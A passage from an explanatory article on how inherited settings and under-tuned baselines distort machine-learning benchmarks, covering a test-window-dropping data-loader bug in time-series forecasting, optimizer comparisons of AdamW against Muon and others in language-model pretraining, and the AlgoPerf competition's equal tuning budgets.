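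The end of the test period must have been unusually hard to forecast. If Qiu and colleagues scored the same trained models each time, the table implies that PatchTST's average error was about 1.40 on the last 113 windows and 0.375 on all the others, while FEDformer's was about 0.84 and 0.392. PatchTST was therefore slightly better for most of the period and much worse at the end, and the batch size determined how much of the end was scored. Those 113 windows all start within less than five days.

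ETTh2 is close to a worst case because the loader never drops more than one batch, and one batch is a larger share of a small dataset. On the 15-minute ETT data, a batch size of 512 drops 161 of 11,425 windows at horizon 96, or 1.4%. The change of leader is also specific to these trained models. In later reruns of the official code with the loader corrected, PatchTST scored 0.367 and FEDformer 0.508 on the same dataset and horizon, so PatchTST led easily with no windows missing. FEDformer's two full-data scores, 0.412 and 0.508, differ by more than any change in the table, presumably because of training settings.

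### How the defect was fixed

Luke Darlow of the University of Edinburgh spotted the error about three years after Informer's release. Turning off the "drop last" option alone made the script crash, which may explain why so many people had left it on. It crashed because it stacked the predictions from all the batches into one array, which works only if every batch has the same size. The fix was to keep the last batch and join the batches end to end.

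Some repositories had already avoided the problem. TimesNet and iTransformer, a transformer that treats each variable as a unit, tested with a batch size of 1, as did TSLib's loader for forecasting. The faulty option was still switched on, but it dropped nothing because a batch of one window is never incomplete. Qiu and colleagues left the option off in their own benchmark. The scores already published remain uncorrected, and a paper that copies an old baseline score reports a result that leaves out the dropped windows.

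### Five tuned models and no clear winner

Brigato and colleagues looked at inherited settings rather than the loader, and tuned five leading models on 14 datasets: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, and two newer designs, TimeMixer and TimeXer. They trained more than 3,500 networks. An automatic tuner tried 40 configurations in each search, from these values:

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
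| Input length | 96, 192, 336, 720 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 |
| Number of layers | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Width of the model | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 |

TimeMixer needed so much memory that it was limited to three layers and a width of 128. The chosen configuration was trained three times, and the scores were averaged over four horizons.

After tuning, the five models performed almost equally well. Their average MSE ranks across the datasets ran from 2.93 to 3.21, and interchangeable models would each average 3.0. On Weather at horizon 96, tuning cut DLinear's error from 0.198 to 0.168. DLinear still came last of the five there, but this gain was larger than its remaining gap to the best model, PatchTST, which had an error of 0.146.

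Small choices in the setup, such as which forecast horizon to report, could change which model appeared best. On ETTh1, the other hourly ETT dataset, DLinear tied for first place at horizon 96, with an error of 0.370, but came last at horizon 720, with an error of 0.561 compared with 0.438 for PatchTST.

Averaging over datasets caused a different problem, because a single dataset could dominate the result. iTransformer had the lowest average error, 0.570 against 0.712 for the runner-up. Nearly all of that lead came from MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings on which errors are far larger than elsewhere. Without it, iTransformer averaged 0.483, and TimeXer, PatchTST and DLinear were between 0.486 and 0.505. TimeMixer's average was 2,408 because training or forecasting went badly wrong at one horizon on one dataset. Its best run there had an error of 1.58.

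Brigato and colleagues built iPatch, which combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST, to show how easily a new method can appear to be the best. It had the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, and the second-best average error, results that a typical paper could have presented as a new state of the art. However, a Friedman test, which checks whether ranks across datasets differ by more than chance would explain, found no significant difference between the models (p = 0.95).

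They do conclude that iPatch beats iTransformer because it won on 11 of 14 datasets, but by their own standards iPatch has not clearly beaten any other model. The two-sided p-value for 11 wins out of 14 is 0.057, which they round to 0.05. This was also the best result from 15 pairwise comparisons, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The main result is also limited because a Friedman test with 14 datasets can miss real differences and does not account for their size. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's error was less than half that of any other original model, which would matter a great deal to someone forecasting brain signals. Brigato and colleagues object to claims of general superiority, but they accept that models may excel on particular datasets and recommend studying the datasets on which models perform differently.

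Their study also kept some inherited settings. It capped training at 15 epochs and kept Informer's patience of 3, so it may have stopped models that learn slowly too early. Tuning each horizon separately would have meant training about 11,000 networks, so they probably chose settings once per dataset and reused them at all four horizons. Their preprint contains a copying error, because its results for Electricity at horizon 192 are identical to those for Weather. The error affects one row in 56 and doesn't change the overall results.

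An expanded version appeared in 2026 as *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. It covers eight models on the same number of datasets, with about 5,000 networks trained for the searches, and reaches the same conclusion.

### Should everyone use one script?

A shared script keeps the data split, scaling and error measure the same across papers, and public code lets outsiders find mistakes. Within weeks of Informer's release, a GitHub user questioned how it scaled the data, and Zhou and colleagues changed the scaling and updated every method's results. Darlow could trace one error through many repositories because their code was public.

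Authors reasonably adjust batch size during training to suit the model or the available memory, but in the affected scripts this also changed which test windows were dropped. If every paper had tested with a batch size of 32, all models would have lost the same windows and the comparisons would have stayed fair, though the scores would have been slightly off. An author who tried several batch sizes and kept the best test score would have favored sizes that dropped hard windows.

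But shared code also makes errors harder to notice. If several teams had written their own loaders, some would probably have kept the last batch, and the conflicting scores might have prompted someone to look for the cause.

A script also affects which baselines people include. Most forecasting repositories can train only neural networks, so results tables often omit older statistical methods. Qiu and colleagues added two of them. On NASDAQ stock data, vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all of them, had an error of 0.462, compared with 0.522 for the best of four recent models. Linear regression narrowly beat the recent models on wind-power data, with 0.583 against 0.590, but did much worse on influenza data, with 4.856 against 0.835. The older methods are therefore useful as baselines but can't replace the newer models in general.

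The benefits of sharing come mostly from the data and scoring code, while much of the harm comes from the training settings in the same files. TFB partly separates the two. It fixes the splits and scoring for everyone, starts each method from the settings in its original paper, and then tries up to eight sets of hyperparameters. Its input lengths include 96, 336 and 512 on the longer datasets, so DLinear can be tested with the longer inputs it needs. Eight sets is few for tuning, but the limit is the same for every method. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026), a survey from September, calls TFB the most comprehensive of the general forecasting benchmarks it covers. Some shared repositories, such as DomainBed for image classification, have included a tuning procedure from the start, whereas Informer's script was written to train and test Informer itself.

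*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that Informer-style testing is reproducible but defines success too narrowly, as a lower average error on a fixed set of datasets and horizons. Fixing the script would not resolve that concern.

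## Language-model optimizers: new methods against an under-tuned AdamW

Language-model researchers have inherited settings too, mostly from a published training recipe rather than a shared script. The setting that matters most is the learning rate of AdamW, the standard optimizer.

For each batch, the training script computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The simplest optimizer moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. More elaborate ones rescale or combine the gradients first, and are meant to reach the same loss with less training.

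Pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, accounts for most of the cost of training, so even a modest improvement in the optimizer would save a lot of money. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, put pretraining's share at over 95% for the language model DeepSeek-V3. They list ten new optimizers whose inventors claimed a speedup over AdamW, at least twofold in nine cases.

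### AdamW and Muon

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Leaving out small corrections, each step is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (average gradient ÷ √average squared gradient) − learning rate × weight decay × old weight

The division makes a weight with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight a little at each step. The learning rate usually rises to a peak during the warm-up and then falls towards zero, and papers report the peak.

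AdamW treats each weight separately, but most of the weights in a language model belong to matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and co-authors released in 2024, updates each matrix as a whole. It first averages the matrix's gradients over recent steps. The average can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with its own strength, and a few strong pairs often dominate. Muon evens them out by keeping the directions and setting every strength to roughly 1. Finding the directions exactly would be slow, so it approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Muon handles only the matrices inside the network's layers, and AdamW trains the rest.

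Soap and Kron, two other recent optimizers, also work on whole matrices. Wen and colleagues call this group matrix-based, and call AdamW and its close relatives scalar-based.

### A learning rate from 2020

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the training settings for a range of model sizes, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters. Many papers on new optimizers used these settings for their AdamW baseline. The papers on Sophia, MARS and Cautious AdamW all did so, and each claimed a twofold speedup.

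Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by tuning only the learning rate in the recipe for a model with about 100 million parameters. A new optimizer no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have matched most of the published claims. Wen had also used the recipe in an earlier paper. The recipe's weakness was partly known, since the first version of the MARS paper reported that AdamW did much better with a learning rate of 0.003.

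In their own search, the best learning rate for AdamW on small models was often 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value, although the batch size and other settings also differed. But 0.008 would also be a poor default for larger models. With 1.2 billion parameters, the best value was 0.002, and training at 0.008 failed, with a final loss of 7.347 instead of 2.905.

The claims about Muon vary with the baseline in the same way. In a public contest to train a small model quickly, Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, later reported that it was twice as fast, but gave AdamW learning rates of only 0.0008 to 0.0009 on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Essential AI found that Muon was 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Soap's inventors, who tuned AdamW separately, claimed that Soap was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues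 measured 1.2 to 1.3 times on their mid-sized models, the closest match between a claim and their measurements.

### Searching one setting at a time

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one, two, four and eight times the amount of data recommended by the 2022 Chinchilla rule, which is about 20 tokens per parameter, and scored each model by its loss on held-out web text.

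For each optimizer, they started from settings close to those in its original paper, then tuned them by coordinate descent. They tried every value on a grid for one hyperparameter while keeping the others fixed, and adopted a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They did this for each hyperparameter in turn, and repeated the round until no change passed the threshold. For AdamW they tuned eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate, weight decay, warm-up and batch size. On a 300-million-parameter model, a longer warm-up reduced AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch then reduced it to 3.263.

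They ran this full search in six combinations of model size and data. For most hyperparameters, one value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six, so these needed no further tuning. In six further combinations, they tuned only the remaining hyperparameters, of which AdamW had four and Muon had one, the learning rate. For the largest model, they predicted the best settings with a formula fitted to smaller models. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, with the least data, improved the loss by no more than 0.003 over the predicted settings.

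To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's losses for each model size:

loss = α × tokens<sup>−B</sup> + β

They then took the final loss of another optimizer and read off how much data AdamW would need to match it:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs for that loss ÷ tokens the other optimizer used

If Muon reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3. The speedup is measured in tokens rather than time, so it leaves out the extra computation that matrix-based optimizers do at every step. Earlier papers report that this overhead is under 10% with a good implementation.

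### What was left of the speedups

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Matrix-based methods reached about 1.3 times its speed on models with up to 520 million parameters, while scalar-based methods averaged less than 1.2 times. In AlgoPerf, a contest with equal tuning budgets, matrix-based methods were also faster than AdamW.

The advantage shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the final losses were:

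| Training data | AdamW | NAdamW, a scalar-based variant | Soap | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × Chinchilla | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.940 | 2.886 |
| 2 × Chinchilla | 2.836 | 2.833 | 2.829 | 2.827 |
| 4 × Chinchilla | 2.787 | 2.785 | 2.783 | 2.780 |
| 8 × Chinchilla | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.749 | 2.748 |

With the most data, Muon's loss was 0.004 lower than AdamW's, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.1. The gap is barely more than the 0.003 improvement that Wen and colleagues required before changing a setting. If AdamW's loss were 0.003 lower, the speedup would be about 1.02, and if it were 0.003 higher, about 1.18. Each optimizer had only one configuration at this size and data budget, with settings from the formula. The result is good evidence that the speedup is far below two, but weaker evidence that it is 1.1 rather than 1.0, which would be no speedup. Muon's lower loss did not lead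 to better scores on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%.

Wen and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss across model sizes, which predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The predicted difference is only about 0.002, which is smaller than the formula's typical error of 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, so the formula is better evidence that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow than that it reverses.

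Their ranking of the matrix-based optimizers is also uncertain. They conclude that Soap overtakes Muon when there is a lot of data per parameter, but at 16 times the Chinchilla amount, the two are tied by their own threshold on the two smallest models. Soap's loss was 3.191 against Muon's 3.192 on the smallest model, and 2.990 against 2.991 on the next size up.

### Why shared settings are not neutral

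Many earlier papers gave every optimizer the same learning rate and weight decay, although the same value can affect different optimizers differently. In a hyperparameter search, Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion.

Lion's high weight decay makes up for its lower learning rate, since each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Lion tends to need a lower learning rate than AdamW because it uses only the sign of the averaged gradient and so moves every weight by the full learning rate, whereas AdamW's steps are usually smaller.

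AdamW's learning rate and weight decay are closely linked. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, trained one model with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, and another with 0.004 and 0.1. The product of the two settings was the same in both runs, and the loss curves nearly overlapped. Coordinate descent changes one setting at a time, which also changes the product, so it can reject a higher learning rate that would have worked with a lower weight decay.

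*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured how much shared hyperparameters exaggerated the gain from a variant of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When the variant and ordinary Muon used the same learning rate and weight decay, the variant seemed to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52. But the product of those two values was about five times too high for ordinary Muon and about four times too high for the variant. The variant also applied only 73% as much decay over the whole run, so the excess hurt it less. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each method, the reduction fell to a factor of 1.03.

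The remaining advantage was small, but the variant did better in all four pairs of runs. The advantage grew somewhat with model size. However, the largest model had only 15 million active parameters, and the larger sizes had one run per setting, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

Even small tuning errors can change the order of two good optimizers. On the 520-million-parameter model with the most data, Soap reached a loss of 2.899 at its best learning rate, but doubling that rate raised the loss to 2.906, the same as MARS's. Wen and colleagues seem to have missed another example in their own appendix. On the smallest model, with 16 times the Chinchilla amount of data, NAdamW had a loss of 3.200, while Muon had 3.202 with a learning rate of 0.008 and 3.192 with 0.004. Their text ranks NAdamW above Muon, which is true only for Muon's worse learning rate.

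Muon may be more sensitive than AdamW to limited tuning. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but had a larger expected loss of performance (13.66% against 7.52%) with only one randomly chosen configuration.

### Loss curves that cross

Researchers often compare optimizers by their training loss curves, and may stop once one curve is clearly lower. Wen and colleagues found that two curves can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through may end with the higher loss.

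Wen, Dang and colleagues explain this by picturing the loss as a river valley. The model makes useful progress by moving slowly along the river, while random differences between batches push it up and down the steep banks. Large steps move it along the river faster but also push it higher up the banks, which raises its measured loss. When the learning rate falls, the model settles near the river, and its loss drops to reflect the progress it has made. In their example, a run with weight decay had a higher loss than one without it for much of the training, but a lower loss at the end.

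A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore a poor substitute for a complete shorter run, which would have reduced its learning rate by then. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final checkpoints. They say Moonshot made one of its comparisons before the learning rate had fully fallen, which probably favoured Muon.

The planned length of a run can also change how optimizers rank. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), SOAP beat AdamW on a 720-million-parameter model up to about the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but AdamW won in longer runs. Many new optimizers looked good in short runs, which also need the least compute.

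### Sophia's data loader

Sophia (2023) estimates how sharply the loss curves along each weight and takes smaller steps where it curves more sharply. Its paper claimed a twofold speedup. Three of its five authors later worked with Wen on the comparison of eleven optimizers that corrected this claim.

Unlike many others, the Sophia team tuned AdamW's peak learning rate. However, its data loader did not shuffle the text completely, and each computer received examples that were related to one another. This made training too unstable for a high learning rate, so the best value for AdamW in that code was much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. AdamW therefore performed worse than it could have, even after tuning. The lower quality of the training text may also have contributed.

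Both optimizers used the same loader, and it isn't obvious why the loader would hurt AdamW more. Sophia limits how far any weight can move in a single step, which might protect it from uneven batches.

With fully shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup for Sophia on models below 500 million parameters. Sophia was slightly worse than AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly better in larger ones. Tuning would not have revealed the fault, because the tuning runs used the faulty code, as they did with the forecasting script that dropped test windows.

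### A rival ranking

Semenov and colleagues published their own comparison at about the same time, training 2,900 models using about 30,000 GPU hours. On their largest model, with 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, an extension of AdamW with a longer memory of past gradients, and MARS, which tries to reduce the noise in the gradients. Muon came behind both, whereas Wen and colleagues ranked it clearly above MARS. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix.

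Wen and colleagues mainly blame the batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on a small model with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor methods that average out noise. The choice of batch size depended partly on the hardware, since larger batches keep more processors busy.

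This explanation fits MARS badly. In the experiments by Semenov and colleagues, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and rose to second place with batches of 262,000 tokens, the opposite of what should have happened if small batches had favoured it. Muon also stayed behind at 720 million parameters, where the batch size was a million tokens.

The learning rate is a more convincing explanation for the larger models. Semenov and colleagues tuned their settings near the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, reused them for longer runs, and guided the search on larger models with results from small ones. For the largest model, they used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 and did not retune them for every optimizer. Wen and colleagues generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best on a model of similar size. They also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the parameters that AdamW trains.

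A test that Semenov and colleagues ran on their smallest model supports this. They tried five learning rates for long runs, and Soap and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value on the grid, so a higher rate might have improved them further. Semenov and colleagues concluded that learning rates from short runs generally carry over to longer ones, but the grid was too narrow to confirm this for Soap and Muon. Nobody appears to have settled this by running both protocols on the same model.

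"Muon" also refers to more than one method. The original did not apply weight decay to the matrices, but a later version does. Semenov and colleagues found that the later version performed much better at every model size they tried, so a paper that uses the original as a baseline can underestimate Muon's performance, just as other papers have underestimated AdamW's.

Semenov and colleagues also traced one reversal to the defaults in popular training code. The Soap paper let the learning rate fall only to 10% of its peak, used very little weight decay, and added an extra term to the loss. When Semenov and colleagues trained a 583-million-parameter model with a final learning rate of 1% of the peak, a weight decay of 0.1 and no extra term, AdamW beat Soap. The Soap team had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but the other settings, inherited from the training code, still affected the result.

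### Hyperball and larger models

If Muon's advantage disappears in large models, it will be of little use to the companies that train them. Wen, Dang and colleagues suspected that weight decay was the cause and proposed Hyperball, which replaces it. Hyperball can be added to AdamW or Muon. It keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant and gives every update a fixed size relative to it:

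new matrix = R × normalize(old matrix − learning rate × R × normalize(update))

Here "normalize" means dividing a matrix by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and R is the matrix's initial size. With ordinary weight decay, the matrix grows or shrinks until the updates and the decay balance, and its size then affects how quickly it can change direction. With Hyperball, the learning rate controls that speed directly.

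At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, while Muon with weight decay was about 10% faster. Hyperball's lead grew with longer training. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across networks of very different depths and widths, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with weight decay. A learning rate copied from a small model would therefore be less likely to put a Hyperball baseline at a disadvantage.

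Other results in the paper are harder to interpret. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Hyperball reduced the number for AdamW from 5,625 to 4,875, but Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without it. In a trial with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the team had chosen the settings for both by hand. According to the AdamW curve from the earlier study, a gap of 0.04 at that size would be worth about twice the training data. That is far more than the 20% to 30% against a carefully tuned baseline, so the 8-billion-parameter AdamW may have been under-tuned. (The extrapolation is rough, and the two studies may have measured the loss on different text.)

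Some developers have adopted Muon for very large models. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2 in 2025, and Xin cites Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 as another example. These examples show that Muon can train very large models, but not how much faster it is than a tuned AdamW.

In a direct comparison from NVIDIA, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (July 2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters on one to three trillion tokens. The larger ones were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, contrary to the forecast that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. The difference mattered most with large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse and the other two did not. Large batches let a company spread training over more processors, so this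 advantage could be valuable even if the saving in data is small.

Khona and colleagues set the learning rates by matching the typical size of the updates across optimizers. When they changed the batch size, they scaled the learning rate by the square root of the change. Matching update sizes is fairer than sharing a raw learning rate, but it still assumes that each optimizer works best with updates of the same size. Wen and colleagues had criticized a similar approach at Moonshot, because AdamW did better with a higher learning rate than the matching rule gave. The NVIDIA results are therefore strong evidence for Muon with huge batches, but weaker evidence for the exact size of its lead over AdamW.

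An optimizer's advantage in pretraining loss may also not last through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (November 2026) tuned both optimizers broadly and reported nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 million to 600 million parameters. Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every data budget, though its lead shrank as the models grew, as Wen and colleagues had found.

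After fine-tuning, Muon outperformed AdamW only when the models had been pretrained on little data. With more pretraining data, the models trained with AdamW learned the new task better and forgot less of their pretraining. On a dataset of math questions and answers, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest.

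## The AlgoPerf competition: giving every method the same tuning budget

Trying more configurations raises a method's best score even when the method stays the same. Wen and colleagues name unequal tuning as one of two reasons comparisons of optimizers have misled people. AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms, addresses this by giving every method the same tuning budget. The size of that budget also affects the results, because some methods need more trials than others to do well.

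### The expected best of n trials

Suppose a researcher trains n randomly chosen configurations and keeps the best one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for how good it will be on average:

expected best = sum over all scores v of v × [P(V ≤ v)<sup>n</sup> − P(V below v)<sup>n</sup>]

Here V is the validation score of one random configuration. The best of n independent trials scores at most v only if every trial does, which has probability P(V ≤ v)<sup>n</sup>. Subtracting P(V < v)<sup>n</sup>, the probability that every trial scores below v, gives the probability that the best score is exactly v. The formula multiplies each score by this probability and adds up the results. The researcher estimates P from the share of already trained configurations that scored at most v, or below v, so the calculation needs no new training runs.

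As an invented example, suppose that five configurations of method A score 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, while five of method B score 50, 55, 60, 70 and 80. The expected best scores are:

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |

Method A wins with up to three trials and method B wins with four or more. B has one excellent configuration, and the chance of finding it rises from 20% with one trial to 59% with four. A paper that reported only the best scores, 74 for A and 80 for B, would correctly show that B can do better, but someone who can run only two trials should choose A.

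The formula allows configurations to repeat, treating the five scores as a sample from a much larger set. If the researcher never repeated a configuration, B would already lead after three trials, by 75.0 to 73.5. Five scores are therefore too few for a reliable estimate; Dodge and colleagues used 50 per model.

In one experiment by Dodge and colleagues, models rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-level scale. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network with fewer than about 10 trials, but lower expected accuracy with more. Another experiment measured the budget in training time. It tested an earlier finding that ELMo, a pretrained model that represents words in context, works better when kept fixed than when fine-tuned. The finding held for budgets of roughly six hours to a day. With ten days, fine-tuning did better,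 and with less than two hours, simpler word representations beat both.

The formula assumes random search, so it doesn't apply to tuning by hand or to automatic tuners that learn from earlier trials. It also can't predict what would happen with more trials than the researcher ran. Readers can't apply it to most published results, because papers often leave out the information it requires. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference against their list of recommended details, which includes the search method and the number of trials, and none reported everything.

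### AlgoPerf's rules

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) proposed AlgoPerf in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, on behalf of a working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. The first competition had eight workloads, each consisting of a dataset, a model, a target score on the validation set and a time limit. The tasks were predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, translating text, predicting properties of molecules, and classifying images and recognizing speech, with two models each for the last two. For example, entrants had to train ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to a validation error of 22.569% within 17.5 hours.

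Entrants supplied only the training algorithm. They could choose a batch size for each workload, but they couldn't change the model or use any other settings specific to a workload. The organizers ran every entry on the same type of machine, with eight V100 GPUs, and measured how long it took to reach each target.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists two sets of rules, each with its own winner:

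| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated situation | Several machines try different configurations in parallel | One machine must do everything in a single run |
| Configurations per workload | Five | One, unless the algorithm tunes itself during the run |
| Time that counts | The time of the fastest configuration | The whole run, including any tuning |
| Time limit | The standard limit | Three times the standard limit |

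Under external tuning, entrants provided either a list of five hyperparameter configurations or a range for each hyperparameter, from which the organizers sampled five configurations. Entrants had to use the same list or ranges for all workloads. Under both sets of rules, the organizers repeated the process five times with different random seeds and used the median time.

The organizers scored each entry by comparing its time on each workload with that of the fastest entry. For each factor from 1 to 4, they calculated the share of workloads on which the entry took at most that many times as long as the fastest, then averaged these shares. An entry that was fastest on every workload would score 1, and an entry that missed the target on a workload got no credit for it. To discourage entrants from tailoring their algorithms to the eight workloads, the organizers also tested each entry on six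 altered versions, which they chose after the submissions were final. If an entry failed on an altered version, it lost its credit for the original.

The organizers had planned to allow 20 configurations under external tuning but cut this to five, mainly to save computing time. Scoring the entries still took about 49,000 hours on the eight-processor machines.

### Results of the first competition

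Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, analysed about 4,000 training runs. The baselines used NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, with separate settings for the two sets of rules. Scores are comparable only within one set of rules:

| Rules | Entry | Score | Average speedup over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| External tuning | Distributed Shampoo | 0.78 | 28% |
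| | Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.71 | 27% |
| | Generalized Adam | 0.64 | 11% |
| | Baseline | 0.57 | – |
| Self-tuning | Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.85 | 8% |
| | Baseline | 0.82 | – |

Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer like Soap and Muon, won its team a $25,000 prize from MLCommons. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights from earlier steps instead of using the usual learning-rate decay schedule. It was the only self-tuning entry that beat the baseline, and the next best scored 0.33.

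These speedups are much smaller than the twofold gains that papers on new optimizers often claim. The averages are rough because when an entry missed a target, Kasimbeg and colleagues assumed it would have reached the target just after the time limit. The entry CASPR Adaptive ranked third by average speedup, at 24%, although it earned credit on only four of the eight workloads.

The official scores penalize such failures more heavily, and the winners won mainly because they trained most of the workloads reliably. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight workloads. No entry reached every target, and only Generalized Adam trained ResNet-50 reliably. The ranking was fairly stable. The molecule workload was the only one whose removal would have changed the external-tuning winner, with Schedule-Free AdamW beating Distributed Shampoo by 0.81 to 0.77.

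Comparing results across the two sets of rules gives a rough idea of how much five configurations help. On the seven workloads that both completed, the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW, with one configuration, was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, which had five. So a better method with good default settings can beat an older one that gets more trials.

But entrants knew the eight workloads in advance and could tune those defaults on them for as long as they liked before submitting. Distributed Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW both entered the external-tuning contest with lists of five chosen configurations. AlgoPerf's equal budget therefore covers tuning during scoring but not the work of choosing those lists. The altered workloads reduced the advantage of such preparation, but a team with more computing power could still prepare more thoroughly.

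It is also unclear how the ranking would have looked with the 20 configurations originally planned. Kasimbeg and colleagues tested how other rule changes would have affected the scores, such as dropping workloads or changing the cut-off of four times the fastest entry's time, but they did not test the effect of the number of configurations.

### AlgoPerf in 2026

A new round of self-tuning results appeared in autumn 2026. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tested 13 entries on nine workloads, including a new language-model training workload. They used newer hardware and cut the time limit for self-tuning entries from 3 times the standard limit to 1.5 times.

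An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568, and an entry labelled AdEMAMix came second with 0.519. AdEMAMix gradually introduces a longer memory of past gradients. This entry was set to phase it in over 500,000 steps, but the longest workload was planned to run for only about 113,000, so the entry barely used the longer memory and was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the longer memory came twelfth, with 0.246.

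Muon entered twice, in versions written for two software frameworks, and came sixth with 0.423 and tenth with 0.285. The versions also differed in their hyperparameters and in how they divided the work among processors. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues changed these one at a time. The framework added 0.012 to the score, the division of work 0.017 and the hyperparameters 0.109. Almost four-fifths of the gap between two entries with the same optimizer therefore came from hyperparameters. (The shares depend somewhat on the order of the changes.)

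The rankings also depended on the targets. When Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues made every target 12% easier, the better Muon entry rose from sixth place to first, because it had narrowly missed several of the original targets and received no credit for them.

They also studied tuning by training 100 random configurations of each of four optimizers on all nine workloads. The fourth optimizer, DiLoCo, alternates between many ordinary AdamW steps and one larger step that combines their effect. In the table, a configuration's score is the time limit divided by its time to reach the target, averaged over the workloads, so a higher score means faster training. Configurations that score 0.20 or less count as failures.

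| | DiLoCo | NAdamW | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations that failed | 1% | 70% | 71% | 85% |
| Best score with one configuration for all workloads | 0.786 | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.583 |
| Best score with a configuration for each workload | 1.279 | 1.509 | 1.973 | 1.403 |
| Highest learning rate tried ÷ lowest | 3.3 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The winner again depends on the budget. With up to five trials, DiLoCo had the highest expected best score, because almost any of its configurations worked. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon overtook it. The first competition allowed five trials, so a contest between these four search spaces under its rules could have favoured an optimizer that loses when everyone has more trials.

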